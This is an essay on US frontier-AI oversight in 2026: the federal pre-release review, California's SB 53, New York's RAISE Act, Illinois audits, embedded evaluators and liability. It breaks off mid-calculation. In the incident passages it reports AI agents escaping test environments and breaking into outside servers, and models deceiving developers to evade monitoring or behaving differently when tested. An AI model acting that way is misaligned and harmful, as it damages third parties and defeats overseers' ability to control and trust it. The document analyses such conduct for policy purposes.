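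The known details of the framework come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

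That last request makes some sense, because officials may learn little about a finished model by testing an unfinished one. But it leaves less time to change the model if they find a problem, and they learn nothing about the months when the company was using earlier versions internally.

Excluding open models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release seems more valuable for open models. The exclusion does less harm if the best open models are well behind the best closed ones, because the government will already have seen similar capabilities, but it would matter a great deal if an American developer released a leading model openly.

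Secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that were not at the briefings might stay out because they know too little about the terms. Publishing the benchmark, however, could help developers train their models to look harmless on it and show attackers which skills worry the NSA. These are decent reasons to classify the test questions, but they do not justify keeping the rules on confidentiality, access and the choice of partners secret.

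Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

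The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres take no money from the developers, so they are independent in a way the accord's auditors are not. The extra step would take time, though, and the order allows only 30 days.

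### When the tester is also customer and regulator

The scheme is formally voluntary, but how free a company is to refuse depends on what it thinks will happen if it does. The officials involved have a lot of other power over developers.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the preview, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. The department had just driven a competitor's two best models off the market, so Altman had reason to take Lutnick's wishes seriously even without a threat.

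The Defense Department has a similar conflict, because it is a large potential customer and also includes the NSA, which decides whether a model is covered. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on the use of its models. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to cooperate with a review even if it thinks the review is pointless.

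Some evidence points the other way. The source who described the request to OpenAI said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also criticised the process in public and still got its broad release within two weeks. But it explained the limited preview as the "strongest path to broader availability", which sounds as though it expected trouble if it refused.

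The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but with significant institutions behind it, which seems right. The clearest test of whether it is voluntary in practice would be whether a developer could decline a review and release its model without consequences. The GPT-5.6 case doesn't provide that test because OpenAI agreed.

The power to choose early users also risks favouritism and retaliation. Access to a leading model a few weeks before competitors is commercially valuable, and the order contains no criteria for who qualifies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but was concerned that it lacked clear criteria for covered models, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Without clear criteria, an official could punish a developer for its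 politics by designating its model, prolonging the review or rejecting its preferred partners. The developer could not compare its treatment with that of others because the threshold is classified, and the order gives it no way to appeal.

A published standard and a list of reasons for rejecting partners would make this kind of abuse easier to detect. Companies would still face pressure to take part, because that pressure comes from powers outside the order.

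### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A unit this small will struggle to test several frontier models in depth if developers release them close together, and it depends heavily on the developers' experts to explain how their models work.

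CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Nobody had replaced Fall permanently by November.

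CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its testers may still be doing good work, but researchers and customers can no longer see or check it.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change. By then the unit also had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

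Some people told the Associated Press that moving testers closer to the president might bring them money and influence. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The White House could also use the arrangement against a company the president disliked. A statute could protect the unit from both kinds of interference by fixing its duties and requiring it to publish. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the unit into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

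The administration may return to compulsory reporting. Jay Clayton's task force is considering requiring developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Unlike tests before release, such reports could cover a company's internal models. The obvious legal basis for ordering them is the Defense Production Act, but if Trump's officials relied on it, they would have to defend much the same reading of the Act as Biden's did.

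## State disclosure laws in California and New York

California already requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027, while federal officials are considering such a requirement. Both states' disclosure laws also require developers to publish safety plans, but developers don't need approval for a model. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill.

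### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That limit made sense because a developer cannot turn off copies that other people have downloaded.

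Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power also had duties. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener softened the bill in August on the industry's advice, removing the penalty for perjury and a proposed state division for frontier models. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

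In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public would get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it.

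The first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a reason to cover more models, whereas the bill's opponents mostly wanted it to do less. A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He was probably more concerned about how much SB 1047 required of developers than about how it determined which models to cover.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the duties on computing providers and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

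The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a company can't escape the law by moving work out of the initial training run. It excludes computing power used to run the finished model. The definition covers unreleased models, so the law can reach research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

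A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it handles the danger of a model getting around its controls during internal use.

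A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

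The law sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model. They can black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

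Officials get some information that the public does not. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

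SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated SB 53. A developer may not block such reports or punish employees for making them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, so a warning should reach the board even if executives dismiss it.

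Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a misleading statement about risk or compliance, fail to report an incident, or fail to follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

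### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. That version barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

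Most of the final text of New York's RAISE Act comes from California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks and release reports as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, which could matter because it gives officials a better reason to reject a vague framework.

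New York also gives companies less time to report incidents than California does, and it gives its regulator more power. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers fund the office. But the final Act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts included, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

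| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal risk | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts |
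| Registration | None | Renewed at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle incident risks | None in the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

New York said in September 2026 that registration would start in November, and it has since opened an online portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Each company must provide its addresses, its contacts for officials and the names of its main owners. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

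The Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. DIGIT does not judge the model, as a licensing body would. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day after a hearing, which comes to $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

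### An imagined break-in

Suppose a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. At 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, its staff discover that an agent has left the test environment, broken into a payroll company's servers and copied customer records. The damage comes to $3 million, and nobody is hurt.

The developer may not have to tell either state. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

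1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

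Losing control of the agent is not enough here, because nobody was hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk, but $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The attorney general could argue that the break-in was part of a larger danger that did materialise, though the company's lawyers would probably disagree.

Whether the company must report the incident then depends on whether the agent deceived the company. It probably has nothing to report if the agent left through a network connection that nobody was watching, but it may if the agent disguised its traffic to fool the company's monitoring. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because this test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception of the developer. The company would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decided that the behaviour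 did not, officials might never learn that the question had come up.

If the company concludes the same morning that it must report, it has until 9 a.m. on March 4 to tell DIGIT and until March 16 to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the agent had entered a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, the company would also have had to alert a suitable authority by the morning of March 2. Under the guidance that National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes, the company would have until April 30 to send DIGIT any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use in that quarter.

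Neither law requires the developer to tell the payroll company about the incident. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the company could not get the report by filing one.

The California office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. DIGIT can also share the report with other agencies, and could adopt a rule requiring companies to supply more information after an incident. Either attorney general could sue if the company reported late, made misleading statements about the risk or broke its own framework. The unwatched connection would violate a framework that promised to monitor all traffic leaving a test environment, but a case would be much harder to win if the framework promised only "appropriate" containment.

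Neither law lets an official order the company to fix its test environment, suspend its tests or turn off the model. Hochul has said New York could also require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This requirement would revive part of SB 1047.

New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the centre's leaders, said it could work on problems such as stopping agents from escaping their test environments, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes, so it would not see the unreleased model in this example.

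The deadlines might have added little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on July 21, 2026, a day after discovering it. If the incident met SB 53's definition, the company had until August 4 to report it. If New York's Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23. A duty to report earlier signs of trouble, such as the message board that staff noticed in May, would have been more useful.

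### SB 53's first year

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made the practice compulsory and gave the attorney general power to enforce it.

Companies can still leave their more ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The voluntary policy contained a pledge to pause training, which Anthropic dropped two months later.

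It is much harder to judge how well incident reporting has worked. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until January 1, 2027, and that summary will combine reports and remove companies' names. The secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported a particular incident.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and had treated its cyber capabilities as "High" under the company's own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards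 only if a model combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and it did not believe this model had that ability. It also said the wording was ambiguous.

The allegation does not prove a violation, but it shows how SB 53 can work. Without the published framework, an outside group would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's conduct. It also shows a weakness in the law, since the state would have to prove what OpenAI's own document required, and ambiguous wording helps the company that wrote it.

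States have mostly acted on AI agents under laws other than frontier disclosure laws, which most states don't have. A few states have sued or are considering suing over agents that unexpectedly entered other companies' websites, generally under consumer protection law, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Consumer protection law applies whether or not an incident could have caused $1 billion in damage.

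New York is still hiring the people who will enforce its Act. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases on November 17, and it was still looking for lawyers later that month.

### Whether disclosure makes companies keep their own rules

Supporters of disclosure can point out that SB 53, unlike the White House accord, lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that ignores its published framework. Employees can compare a manager's decision with a written commitment and report a violation. The state also doesn't have to specify safety methods that may be out of date within a year.

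Under these laws, each company decides how much to promise. A company that commits to stop training at a defined level of danger takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, so its lawyers have a reason to remove the commitments that would be most useful to the public. A company can also weaken its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. Publicity may discourage this, but the reaction to Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that companies can withstand the criticism.

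The fines are too small to change this calculation much. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company whose revenue is just above $500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. At that rate, New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about four and a half minutes of revenue.

One episode could produce several violations. If a court separately counted a late report, a misleading statement and a failure to follow the company's own framework, the maximum fine would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a single harmful violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. A lawsuit under the present laws might still hurt a company more than the fine, because internal documents could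 become public and customers might leave.

Disclosure is thus most useful against a company that has broken a clear promise, and much less useful against one that promises little. New York could narrow that gap by enforcing the words "in detail" and using DIGIT's power to write rules, and its research centre is due to help review the frameworks. But a detailed framework can still be inadequate, and neither state requires an outsider to check whether the company follows it. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires that check.

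## Independent audits and liability for harm

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The state can then leave most of the detailed inspection to private specialists, whom it would struggle to recruit itself. Liability needs even fewer officials, because the people harmed usually bring the case and a court decides what the company owes them.

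### Regulatory markets

Auditors normally check whether a company follows rules that somebody else wrote. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that private regulators write the detailed rules as well. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license these regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would also develop the tools for checking compliance and oversee its clients directly. The government would oversee the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

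Their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains how the competition would work. Several regulators hold licences in each field, so a company can switch between them. In theory, regulators cannot attract clients by being lenient, because each must show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government requires. They compete on cost and convenience. For instance, a regulator might win clients with monitoring software that replaces weeks of paperwork.

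The scheme depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. The government could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles for self-driving cars and find out fairly soon whether a regulator's clients were meeting it. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose the government wants the chance of a catastrophe to stay below 0.1% a year, but one regulator's clients are running a risk of 5% a year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is still 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the regulator would probably keep its licence. To catch it, officials would have to judge its methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to get from regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

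*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using legal protection to encourage developers to meet standards set by private bodies. A government commission would license several of these bodies, audit them periodically and decide whether to renew their licences. Developers that met a body's standards would get a "safe harbor" from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm, but could lose it if they broke the rules. The obvious drawback is that people harmed by a certified developer could lose their claim even if the private body had been careless.

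### Three state laws of 2026

California's SB 813 began as something close to that bargain. In the early draft that LegiPlex summarises, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise.

The bill seems to have lost its legal protection for developers before Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The summary from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, describes a voluntary framework with no defence against lawsuits. California's Government Operations Agency will oversee "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to identify safety standards. A developer could still show a jury a favourable assessment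 as evidence that it took care, but the jury could give it little or no weight.

An analysis for the California Assembly lists two kinds of audit that these organisations could perform. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second could be much more demanding, depending on what the standard requires.

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. But neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

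Illinois requires independent audits under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The act borrows most of its definitions and disclosure duties from California and New York and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit requirement starts a year later. It covers large developers, using the same $500 million revenue test as California's law. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with the same maximum fines as in New York (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

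The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the Act, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Because the Act follows California's model, the auditor will presumably spend much of the audit checking whether the company follows its own safety framework, even if that framework is weak.

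Even so, an auditor could ask to see which safeguards were in place, which the Midas Project could not do when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework.

Illinois must also set up a way for members of the public to report incidents. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company could report it directly to the state, even if the developer had decided that the incident did not meet the legal definition. Congress could still override the Act before the first audit.

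### What an audit of a frontier developer examines

Many outside assessments so far have tested a model by giving it questions or tasks and studying its responses, to measure what it can do or to find bad behaviour. An audit also examines the company, including who can use an unreleased model, what the monitoring covers, and how managers responded to the last warning.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has tried to define how thorough an audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which came out of this work, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, called "limited assurance", auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They use several versions of it through the kind of access customers have, and they see limited private information.

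The second level takes months at least. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of key systems and can test models with the safeguards removed. They examine samples of training logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, its safety decisions and its past incidents. They also interview staff in several departments. The higher levels require more access, and at the highest level the checks are continuous and meant to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor.

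An audit at the first level would probably have missed the danger to Hugging Face, but auditors at the second level could have asked about the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the dates of the incident support its argument.

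Auditors need enough time as well as access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

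The science of testing AI models is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from one model to many agents working together. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed standards, but there is no equivalent standard for how safe a frontier model should be. An AI auditor can therefore more easily verify that a company followed a procedure than that the procedure was good enough.

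### Who picks and pays the auditor

Financial auditing had detailed standards long before Enron, but they did not prevent its collapse. Enron was a Texas energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it challenged the accounts.

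Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. It also created a public board to inspect auditing firms and punish bad work.

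Companies still pay their own auditors, and the results are mixed. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors concentrate on risky ones, but the finding suggests that auditors need to be inspected too.

A stronger change is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited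 later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because only a few groups can do the audits. The shortage also makes it harder to punish a bad auditor. After prosecutors charged the accounting firm Andersen with obstructing justice, it collapsed, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. Regulators have had reason to avoid losing another. A central fund looks more practical. Each developer could pay a fee based on its revenue, and an independent body could decide who gets the money.

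### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI offered more access than the law required. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what such access should involve. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, speak directly to staff, and be able to report incidents.

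Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but said funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

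The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, accept payment that depends on its findings, or have other significant business with a developer. Accenture has difficulty meeting the last condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. This looks much like Andersen's position at Enron, although nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's work.

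Anthropic was also talking to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator needs people who understand frontier models, and many people with that expertise have worked at a developer or know people who do.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in early October, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Such removals can be reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or an unrepaired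 security flaw, but readers may need the same details to judge the risk.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whichever account is correct, staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

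On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the groups' tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which employees they can speak to |
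| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

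Apollo's terms with OpenAI govern what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that managers had ignored a security alert, Apollo could publish the claim if it found the alert and the response in the records it was allowed to see. If it didn't find them and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused and that this limited its conclusions.

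These terms fall short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought the assessors were well chosen and their work was valuable, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

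Still, outside evaluators have told the public things it would not otherwise know. NPR credits them with raising awareness of safety risks and cites a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. That report led to calls for new regulation. But both companies can end or narrow the arrangements at any time, and neither has to act on the findings.

### Negligence, strict liability and causation

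A court can order a company to pay whether or not it agreed to any inspection. American courts decide most claims for accidental harm under the law of negligence. The injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent:

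B < P x L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the reduction in its probability. Suppose that better isolation of a test network costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.04 x $100 million = $4 million, so a company that omits it is negligent.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. The choice between strict liability and negligence matters for frontier AI because nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer intends. A developer could use the best safeguards known and still lose control of an agent. The victim would then bear the loss under a negligence rule, while strict liability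 would shift it to the developer. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to consider whether to train a risky model at all, which courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

Opponents of liability argue that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but capture only part of their benefits, so it might withhold models that would do more good than harm. Liability would burden small firms more than Google or Meta.

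Both rules require proof that the company caused the harm. Causation would be fairly easy to prove for the Hugging Face break-in because records show what OpenAI's agents did. It would be much harder to prove if a criminal used a model's advice to make a pathogen. The developer could argue that the criminal would have found the same information in a textbook, and that someone else's deliberate crime relieves the developer of responsibility. If strangers had copied and altered an open model, its original developer would have a further defence.

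The developer usually holds the best evidence too. A published audit that warned about a badly isolated test network would be very useful to someone suing over a later break-in, so the company's lawyers would have a reason to prefer vague audits.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a victim who proves their whole case can collect only what the company has. If a developer worth $1 trillion trains a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion of it.

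Expected harm: 0.01 x $10 trillion = $100 billion

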